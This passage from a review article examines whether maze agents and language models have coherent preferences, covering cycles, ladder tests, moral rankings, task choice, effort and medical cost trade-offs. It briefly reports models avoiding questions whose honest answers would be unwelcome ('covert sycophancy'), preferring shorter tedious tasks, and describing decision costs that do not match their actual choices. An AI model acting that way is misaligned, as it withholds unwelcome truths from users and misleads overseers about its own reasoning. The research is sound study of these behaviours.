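| Feature scores fitted to each agent's choices | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| Object scores fitted to each agent's choices | 7,152 | 0.092 |

The loss was almost the same, 0.153, for agents that Brown and Young had left out when fitting the method. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances. Among pairs with a clear favourite, the method identified it 79 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent when the shares included episodes that ended without an object.

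Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring only the order of the stages made little difference. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their method may not capture them fully. They also acknowledge that they used only one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained every agent in mazes, in at most two stages. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate contributions from its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

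The method also gives every object a single value, so no setting of its 57 numbers could represent cyclic preferences. If an agent had a few cycles, the method would fit it by averaging over them.

The last row of the table is a better test of coherence, because it shows the lowest loss any set of scores can achieve. If the agents' choices followed such scores, chance variation over 100 episodes would leave a loss of about 0.01. The actual loss is about nine times as high, so the agents depart from the Bradley-Terry model by more than sampling noise can explain.

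The agents' preferences may still be consistent, because an agent can touch one object by accident on its way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by placing an invisible object in a five-by-five maze. Their agent stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time while heading for the visible one, so they treated a score of 80 per cent as a full preference.

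An agent can have a perfect ranking and still fail the test. If it always heads for the object it ranks higher, but touches the other one first by accident in a fifth of episodes, it will reach A before B 80 per cent of the time, and B before C 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that it will reach A before C 94 per cent of the time, but it will do so only 80 per cent of the time. Accidents should be rarer in Brown and Young's larger mazes, though they could still explain part of the gap.

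### The same training with a different seed

Brown and Young trained each agent only once. A training run depends on a *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already shown that changing only the seed can change what an agent prefers.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from one of the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. To study it, they built a simpler maze, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. Their first experiment tested 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving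 at random.

Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and a few had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, the agents disagreed much more. Many went to the green line and others to the yellow gem, and both groups were equally good at reaching the object they went for.

The likely reason is the way a computer stores colours. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both. All three methods earn full reward in training, and which one the agent learns depends on chance. An agent that uses the green grid can still find a green line but has difficulty detecting a red one.

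To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the patterned backgrounds and trained another 100 agents. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

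Another result doesn't fit this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in only one of the three grids, and expected them all to behave alike. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents chose each. The researchers could not explain why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Agent 439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Someone who had trained only a few dozen agents would probably never have seen this preference.

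These results make it risky to draw strong conclusions from the ranking of any single agent in Brown and Young's experiment. Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the effect of shape, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular agent would have the same ranking if retrained. The two studies also differ in that colour explained much of the behaviour in one, while shape usually mattered more in the other. Both used networks designed for images, so a general preference for shape in such networks cannot be the whole explanation.

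Agents trained with different seeds may each have a consistent ranking even when they disagree with one another, so their disagreement is not a form of incoherence. But pooling their choices could produce a cycle that no single agent has, just as a board can have cyclic preferences when none of its members does. Researchers therefore have to count cycles separately for each agent.

### A reported cycle

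Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention one cycle in a single agent, which seems to be the closest thing to a direct report of cyclic choices in a trained maze agent. Agent 6406, one of the 512 trained on the white line, slightly preferred a cyan line to a yellow one, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. The researchers tested each pair in 1,000 mazes, and the shares were between 45 and 50 per cent. They call the cycle almost surely a statistical artefact.

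They are probably right. Cyan, yellow and purple each appear in two of the three grids, so an agent that uses all three grids equally would have no reason to prefer any of these colours. Indifferent agents show a cycle on a quarter of triples, so finding none among 512 agents would be surprising. A share of 45 per cent in 1,000 mazes would be unusual for a single indifferent agent, but much less so for the most striking case among hundreds. Every agent also faced the same mazes, so a small imbalance in where the objects were placed could have skewed the results.

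Research on people and animals has had the same difficulty. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined Tversky's original experiment and more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice. They found pervasive methodological problems and no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. They argue that a claim of intransitivity needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt.

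Cycles can also appear in an agent's movements, when it keeps returning to the same situation without making progress. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a 2024 forum post, describes a test that should detect such behaviour in Taxi, a simple simulation in which the agent collects a passenger and delivers them to the right place. The test uses a classifier trained to distinguish 50 policies trained on rewards given only for final states from 50 trained on random rewards for every move. A policy counts as more coherent if the classifier rates it as more similar to the first group.

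The author then took policies that performed well in Taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that they got stuck in loops. The classifier correctly rated the altered policies as less coherent. Because the author added the loops deliberately, this result shows only that the test can detect them, not that training produces them. The test also needs more work, because its ratings began to fall for agents trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, with no obvious reason to think the longer training had made them less coherent.

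Brown and Young's data would allow a more direct search for cyclic preferences. If every episode ended at an object, an agent with no preferences would have about 25 triples by chance in which it chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by at least 55 episodes to 45, so cycles with such small margins would mean little. But a cycle with margins of at least 65 to 35 in all three pairs would almost never arise by chance, even among 298 agents with no preferences. Finding one, and finding it again in new mazes, would be good evidence that ordinary training can produce an agent with cyclic preferences.

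## Do language models' stated choices form a consistent ranking?

Language models choose fairly consistently between outcomes that differ a lot, and much less consistently between outcomes that are close. This evidence comes from stated preferences, where a model reads two descriptions and names the one it would prefer, but its choice has no effect. These questions are easy to ask, so researchers can cover a far wider range of options than the coloured shapes in a maze.

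### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues set the pattern for this research in February 2025. They drew up a list of 500 outcomes (510 by a later count), such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models on it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes labelled A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to answer with one letter.
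2. Ask ten times in that order and ten times with the outcomes swapped. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome is the estimated probability that the model prefers it.
3. Repeat this for a sample of pairs. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which the default sample is about 9,000. After a random first batch, the program concentrates on outcomes that seem close in utility and have appeared in few comparisons.
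4. Fit a utility to each outcome.
5. Check the utilities on pairs left out of the fitting. A prediction is correct if the model usually chose the outcome with the higher utility.

For the fourth step they used a *Thurstonian model*, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

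where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the two averages are the same. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this model allows some outcomes to have more variable utilities than others.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3 per cent, meaning that it typically chose the same outcome in about 18 of its 20 answers. The random program's average confidence was 58.7 per cent rather than 50, because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten to ten.

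Larger models had fewer cycles, and the largest had cycles in under 1 per cent of triples. GPT-4o's rate was about 2.5 per cent, if the published logarithms are to base 10. On that assumption, the random program's rate was 33 per cent, more than the 25 per cent expected from coin flips, perhaps because of how the calculation treats ties. The fit also improved with scale. Across models, its accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

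### Averaging over both orders

Swapping the order of the outcomes in the second step has a large effect on the results. If a model answers "A" all 20 times, ten answers favour one outcome and ten favour the other, so the procedure records a preference of 50 per cent. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" when it had no firm preference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret such habits as indifference. Their main evidence is that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better for a wide range of models.

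This shows that the model's habit of favoring one letter mostly affects choices between outcomes close in utility. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent between those outcomes, because a model with a weak preference and a strong habit of answering "A" would also look indifferent after averaging over the two orders. Averaging also hides whether the model's choices in each order alone would form the same ranking.

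GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across other changes to the questions: asking them in seven languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, and putting long stretches of unrelated software code before them. But a correlation over 500 very different outcomes can stay high even if many adjacent outcomes in the ranking swap places.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, which the maze experiments could not do. For example, they compared the utility that a model's choices implied for an even chance of $100 or nothing with the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The gap was smaller in more capable models, and its size had a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU score. This is some evidence that the models' choices fit expected utility and not just a consistent ranking, although a small average gap doesn't show that any model satisfies the independence axiom.

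### The same result in newer models

Later studies using the same method also found that utilities fit models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four kinds of outcome (religion, animals, countries and policy). The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and kind of outcome.

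Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 about every pair of 144 teaching scenarios, rather than only a sample of them, ten times each. Utilities matched 92.79 per cent of its preferences, and 99.78 per cent of the sampled triples contained no cycle.

These percentages are high partly because many of the comparisons were easy. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 educational principles: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that went against it. Suppose a model always preferred the first kind to the second and the second to the third, but chose at random between scenarios of the same kind. A ranking would predict about 84 per cent of its choices, and about 97.3 per cent of triples would contain no cycle. Entirely random choices would give 75 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 99.78 per cent, so preferring good teaching to bad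 is enough to produce most of the difference. But GPT-5.1 had only a twelfth as many cycles as this imaginary model, so it must also be fairly consistent within each kind.

### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a fixed list is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to the original, it should also prefer the improved version to B. Otherwise, its preferences form a cycle.

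They selected outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list in which a valued feature could be stronger or weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a "ladder" of seven levels with the original in the middle. The versions differ in quality rather than quantity, so a poor generator might become an excellent one but not five generators. To keep a ladder, they required GPT-5.5 to choose the better version in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons and put all seven levels in the intended order. GPT-5.5 also looked for steps that changed something besides the chosen feature. These checks left 100 of the 146 ladders.

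Ajayi and colleagues compared every level with the same 30 statements, again asking ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one level to the next.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
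| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that reasoning before answering helps. Reasoning improved every version of GPT-5.4 by at least 17 percentage points, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. GPT-5.4 Mini also did better than the full GPT-5.4, which has led to a dispute over whether greater capability makes models more coherent.

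When GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose directly between two levels of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99.0 per cent of the time, so the models' failures were not caused by misunderstanding which version was better. But when the alternative was an unrelated statement, it chose at least one better version less often than a worse one on more than half of the curves.

### How strict is the ladder test?

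A curve fails if the win rate drops at a single step from 50 to 45 per cent, a difference of one answer in 20. Suppose a model gives independent answers, and its true chance of choosing the ladder statement rises steadily from 20 per cent at the bottom level to 80 per cent at the top. This model is perfectly consistent in the Bradley-Terry sense, but only about 19 per cent of its curves would pass, because a random dip at any of the six steps is enough to fail. About a fifth of its curves would fail even if its answers were practically certain at every level except two neighbouring ones, where its chances were 45 and 55 per cent.

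Random variation probably explains less of the actual results. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its answers, to zero. A model then tends to give the same answer each time it sees exactly the same question. They also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. The 20 answers may therefore be mostly repeats of two answers, one for each order, and many of the dips must be repeatable reactions to the wording of a particular level.

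The test can also be too lenient. A flat curve passes, so a model can pass without responding to the improvements if it rejects all seven versions in favour of some very attractive statement. To check for this, Ajayi and colleagues used a statistical test for a rising trend. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1 per cent of curves but showed a significant trend on only 58.0 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of its curves passed without a significant trend. GPT-5.4 without reasoning showed a trend on 77.2 per cent of curves but passed on only 41.3 per cent, so at least 36 per cent of its curves had both a rising trend and a dip. The trend test treats all 20 answers as independent, which probably makes it find too many trends. The pass rates are therefore a poor guide to which model is most coherent.

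Another less strict measure is how closely the seven win rates follow the best-fitting curve that rises or falls without reversing. The average R² was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit, so most dips were small compared with the overall pattern. But a high R² doesn't guarantee that the model favours better versions, because the best-fitting curve may be a falling one.

Ajayi and colleagues also tried to predict held-out choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula with one number for the effect of moving up a level and one for the difficulty of each of the 30 statements. They fitted it on four fifths of the combinations of level and statement and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen win for the ladder above a randomly chosen loss, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The average score was 91.8 per cent. When they shuffled the levels and refitted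 the formula, the average fell to 66.4 per cent, which is still above 50 because some statements are easier to beat than others. Knowing the true level significantly improved the predictions for about 95 per cent of the ladders.

These results suggest that the models respond to large improvements but often get small ones wrong. How serious these mistakes are depends on the test of coherence. If the model prefers the better version in a direct choice, any drop in the true win rate conflicts with Bradley-Terry scores, because the option with the higher score must do better against every rival. The drop produces a cycle only if it crosses 50 per cent, so that the model usually picks level 4 over the statement, the statement over level 5, and level 5 over level 4. The pass rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

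The ladders also give reason for doubt. GPT-5.5 checked each of the six steps ten times for unintended changes, and only 9 of the 146 ladders passed on every step. Ajayi and colleagues also kept 115 ladders with inconclusive results, so at least 91 of the final 100 come from that group. They acknowledge that some neighbouring levels may be too similar for a model to tell apart. The models' near-perfect direct choices are evidence against this, but two similar sentences are easier to tell apart side by side than when each is paired with something unrelated.

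Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, they averaged 89 per cent for life and species but 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text about contested values. But there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so a few badly written steps could also explain the difference.

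### Ranking moral wrongs

Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick to see whether each model's choices would rank seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two misdeeds that violated different principles, from the 21 possible pairs, and asked which was morally worse. For example, a question might compare a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel with a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

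They used six sets of misdeeds, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices, which they analysed separately. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of estimating it from repeated answers, so sampling noise could not cause failures. This required turning reasoning off.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit one ranking decisively | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
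|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

"Decisively" means at least nine times in ten on every pair. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the rankings were weak or unstable and that only GPT-5.2 came close to the structure a competent moral judge would need. They think researchers should show that a model's choices have this structure before asking whether its values match ours.

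A single cycle among a set's 35 triples is enough to fail it, so the 40 per cent failure rate makes the choices look less consistent than they were. The researchers' full list of violations has 39 cycles among the 2,100 triples, or just under 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 failed two sets, each with one cycle. If a model chose at random, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. So the models' choices were far from random and nearly free of cycles, much as Mazeika and colleagues found on their longer list.

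The effect of presentation order is more damaging. Swapping the two misdeeds in every question changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. On the most severe misdeeds, Grok's ranking after the swap was almost exactly the reverse of its ranking before. One of these two rankings was the only one that Grok followed decisively, so Grok passed the strictest test of transitivity even though its choices depended mainly on which misdeed came first.

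Averaging hides this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any of the 12 sets. GPT-5.2's matched two, although the paper's abstract reports no matches. If answers in the two orders partly cancel out, the average is closer to 50 per cent, and weak preferences pass the mixture test more easily. For example, a cycle in which the model picks each option over the next 90 per cent of the time fails the test, but the same cycle at 60 per cent passes.

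The rankings could reasonably differ between sets, since some acts of disloyalty are more serious than others. Human raters also judged the physical harms to be more severe than the disloyalty in every set, so the averaged ranking may reflect the choice of examples as much as a view about principles. But the order of two options is morally irrelevant, and a model that compared the misdeeds themselves would not reverse its answer when the order was swapped.

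### Is there one ranking underneath?

Some inconsistency remains even when the order and wording stay fixed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with freely available weights on four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

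They tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A model that has one score for each option and adds the same kind of random noise to every score will meet this condition. The ladder test relies on the same principle. On every task, every model broke the condition more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

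This rules out Bradley-Terry scores, but not necessarily the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because the noise in those utilities can differ between outcomes. An outcome with a slightly higher average utility but much more variation can lose to a poor alternative more often than a less variable outcome does. The choices could therefore still fit a single ranking by average utility, although that ranking would not predict how reliably the language model follows it.

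Chawla and colleagues propose that models draw on several rankings, each internally consistent. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture, but their test allows no error. Chawla and colleagues' mixture includes random answers but doesn't separately account for wording or order, so some of its rankings might describe reactions to how the question was asked.

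The factual tasks show that inconsistent choices need not come from conflicting values. Cities have a correct order by population, so a model that ranks them inconsistently is making a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver broke the condition 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for all triples.

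### Why a good fit can hide small failures

Most pairs on a long and varied list are far apart, so a model can look consistent overall even if it answers at random on close pairs. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes but answers at random whenever two of them are within 40 places of each other. Its ranking would still predict about 92 per cent of its choices over all pairs, and just under 1 per cent of triples would contain a cycle. These figures are close to GPT-4o's accuracy and the largest models' cycle rate. But if all seven levels of a ladder and the statement they were compared with lay within 40 places of each other, the model would answer at random at every level, and almost none of those curves would pass.

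GPT-4o is probably more consistent than this imaginary model. Mazeika and colleagues' program selected pairs of closely ranked options, and if the held-out pairs were selected the same way, 92 per cent is a better result than it seems. But the overall accuracy can't show how a model chooses between closely ranked options, because it also includes easy choices, such as the one between a coffee mug and a fall in world poverty.

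A utility function fitted to a fixed list also doesn't constrain what happens when someone adds an option. Each outcome gets its own number, and the fitting doesn't require a better version of an outcome to get a higher number than the original. A model could rank every statement on a ladder consistently and still fail by putting level 5 below level 4. GPT-5.4's direct choices show that it usually doesn't do this, so its dips more likely come from how it compares each level with something unrelated.

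The fitted utilities are therefore good evidence about a model's broad priorities, such as whether it would rather see poverty fall or receive a kayak. They are much weaker evidence about which of two similar policies it would favour, especially if the ranking rests only on an average over both orders of presenting the options.

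## Do a language model's stated preferences guide what it does?

A language model can state consistent preferences even if those statements don't influence anything else it does. Its training text is full of comparisons between good and bad outcomes, so a model that had only learned how people make such comparisons would still rank a fall in world poverty above getting a kayak every time.

A model's answers can also be consistent within one question format but differ between formats. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a 42-item questionnaire about its own well-being, with each item in a separate conversation. Over 20 repetitions, its total score averaged 178 on a scale from 42 to 294, with a standard deviation of only 5. When they told the model to put its answers in a block of Python code, the average rose to 204 and the scores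 were just as steady.

*Revealed preferences* are the ones an agent shows when it has to carry out its choice or live with the result. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found substantial differences between the values models state and the choices they make. But in one of those studies, Gu and colleagues only made the question more specific. They asked the model whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and then told it that it was controlling a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the second question is also hypothetical, since the model has no reason to think there is a trolley.

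### Choosing a task and then doing it

In three experiments, Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten companies choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose.

| Choice | Options | Choices per model |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter or longer version of the same task | Six kinds of task, three tedious and three creative | 900 |
| Which of two questions to answer | 200 questions in ten categories, most from the website Quora | 900 |
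| Which of two professional tasks to begin | 180 tasks from nine industries | 720 |

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals, and the creative ones included inventing metaphors and crossword clues. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even after the researchers adjusted for output length. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that do not, though the second estimate is less certain.

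Wang and colleagues conclude that models are averse to tedium. They find this surprising because developers train models to be helpful assistants, and many users want help with tedious work. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, had right and wrong answers. Every extra temperature conversion is another chance for a mistake, so a model trained to avoid mistakes might also prefer the shorter list.

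In the second experiment, models avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome. With the other labelled features held constant, these questions scored 310 Elo points lower, which means a model would choose a similar question without this feature about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids saying something unpleasant rather than flattering the user. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the models themselves labelled the questions and often disagreed about which answers would be unwelcome.

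Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure". To create this category, the researchers let the models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to turn some of the results into questions that would prompt similar answers. In the third experiment, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest.

These choices had a consequence because the model had to begin the task it picked. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models did not know they would. Economists use the same design with people, who have a reason to choose truthfully because they care about what they will get. But this experiment is partly meant to find out whether a model cares which task it does. The model also names its choice before it starts, when asked which option it prefers, so it could produce that answer in the same way as any other stated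 preference. Testing whether the consequence matters would require giving the same models the same pairs without making them do the work.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

A preference might also affect how well a model does a task. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4 per cent of their held-out choices.

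Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, the model was told that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 people in Kenya from a terminal illness, if its entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which version was better, without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

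The researchers also tried three other changes to the prompt, to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort.

| Comparison | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

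The preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The instruction to make an effort had a reliable effect in 25 of them, so the models were not already doing their best. A larger gap in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect is probably small.

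Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent stated preferences are not evidence that a model is motivated to bring about what it prefers. The experiment supports this for effort, though a model that cared about the outcome would still have no reason to work harder if it did not believe in the sponsor. An instruction to try harder, by contrast, works whether or not the competition is real.

The models did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This complicates the explanation above, because it means the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor was offering. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the poorer work may be a milder form of refusal. In three of the four kinds of outcome, by contrast, even the less preferred option was good, such as saving one person from a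 different country.

These results do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who measured which task a model picks, not how well it performs the task. A model can reliably choose one task over another and still put the same effort into both. Similarly, a study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

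### Medical decisions and the costs behind them

A model's stated preferences could also misdescribe how it weighs one thing against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), using medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

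The best choice depends on the probability of disease and on the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. Suppose these penalties are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of disease is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a diagnosis and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling the disease out. Both exceed 0.5, so the model should defer. At 60 per cent, the expected penalty for a diagnosis falls to 0.4, so the model should make the diagnosis.

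Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs that best explained the models' decisions. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched those implied by each set of costs.

| Model | Fitted costs | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
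| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

Yamin and colleagues call the models' consistency "substantial but imperfect", while Wang and colleagues call it only moderate. The more cautious description seems better. The fitting procedure chose costs to match these same decisions, which gives the fitted costs an advantage over the costs the models reported. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time. A model that always defers gets a perfect score, because a low enough cost of deferral explains all its decisions, but they reveal very little about how it weighs false alarms against missed cases.

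The right-hand column shows that consistency improved when the prompt included the model's own estimate of the probability. But the fitted costs also changed, as if deferring now had a higher cost. If a model had settled costs and was already using its estimate, a reminder of that estimate should have changed neither its consistency nor its fitted costs. The models also had trouble adopting costs that the researchers gave them. Their decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

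Still, Yamin and colleagues could use the fitted costs to predict how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the costs in the prompt. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. A model's past decisions can therefore predict its later ones better than its own account of them does, but whether past decisions should also define its objective is a separate question.

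In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) similarly found that models' preferences, as measured by tests, did not consistently predict how they played games. They used 15 standard tests to measure how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflicted, such as sharing a resource that could run out. A description fitted to a model's play in one game did help to predict its play in the others.

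When a model's stated preferences fail to predict its behaviour, the behaviour may still follow a consistent pattern that the questions didn't reveal. That pattern may include habits as well as values. Abels and colleagues also fitted habits such as looking only one step ahead and repeating the previous action, and some of these may carry over from game to game.

### Paying to read the preferred letters

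In their main experiment, Tagliabue and Dung compared what three Claude models said they liked with where they went in a simple virtual building. They first asked each model many times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often mentioned topics such as consciousness and understanding. The researchers then built four rooms, each with 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model, respectively.

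Each model first toured all the rooms and then explored freely in ten sessions. Opus 4 took 42 per cent of the letters it read from the room with its favourite topics, and Sonnet 4 took 55 per cent. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, took 26 per cent, about what would be expected with no preference. So stated interests predicted behaviour for the two newer models.

In another ten sessions, the researchers began charging for entry once a model had read four letters. The favourite room cost 20 coins and the room with criticism cost 2. The favourite room's share fell to 36 per cent for Opus 4 and 28 per cent for Sonnet 4. Tagliabue and Dung think this still indicates a strong preference, because people usually buy much less of something that costs ten times as much as the alternative.

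This comparison is weak because the charge hardly limited the models. They had 200 coins, and one payment let them read every letter in a room. Opus 4 usually finished with more than 125 coins unspent. It also read more letters from its favourite room, 6.0 per session instead of 4.6. The share fell only because it read even more of the others. Sonnet 4 did read fewer of its favourite letters, but it often didn't understand that it could stay in a room after paying.

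The effect of rewards is easier to interpret. When the room with criticism paid 20 coins per visit and the favourite room paid 2, Opus 4 read about the same number of letters in each. Sonnet 4 read 4.6 letters of criticism per session and 2.5 letters from its favourite room. Sonnet 3.7 mostly went in and out of the room with criticism without reading anything, and averaged over 1,000 coins per session.

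The coins could not buy anything in these sessions, and nobody had told the models to collect them. The models may have treated the payments as a hint about what they were supposed to do, as a player would in most games. They gave up favourite letters for coins, which shows that their stated interests are a poor guide to what they will do once another apparent goal is available. This trade is not incoherent in itself, since an agent can value both letters and coins.

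### Does consistency grow with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in the stated choices of more capable models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in choices that models had to carry out. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycle probability (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67.

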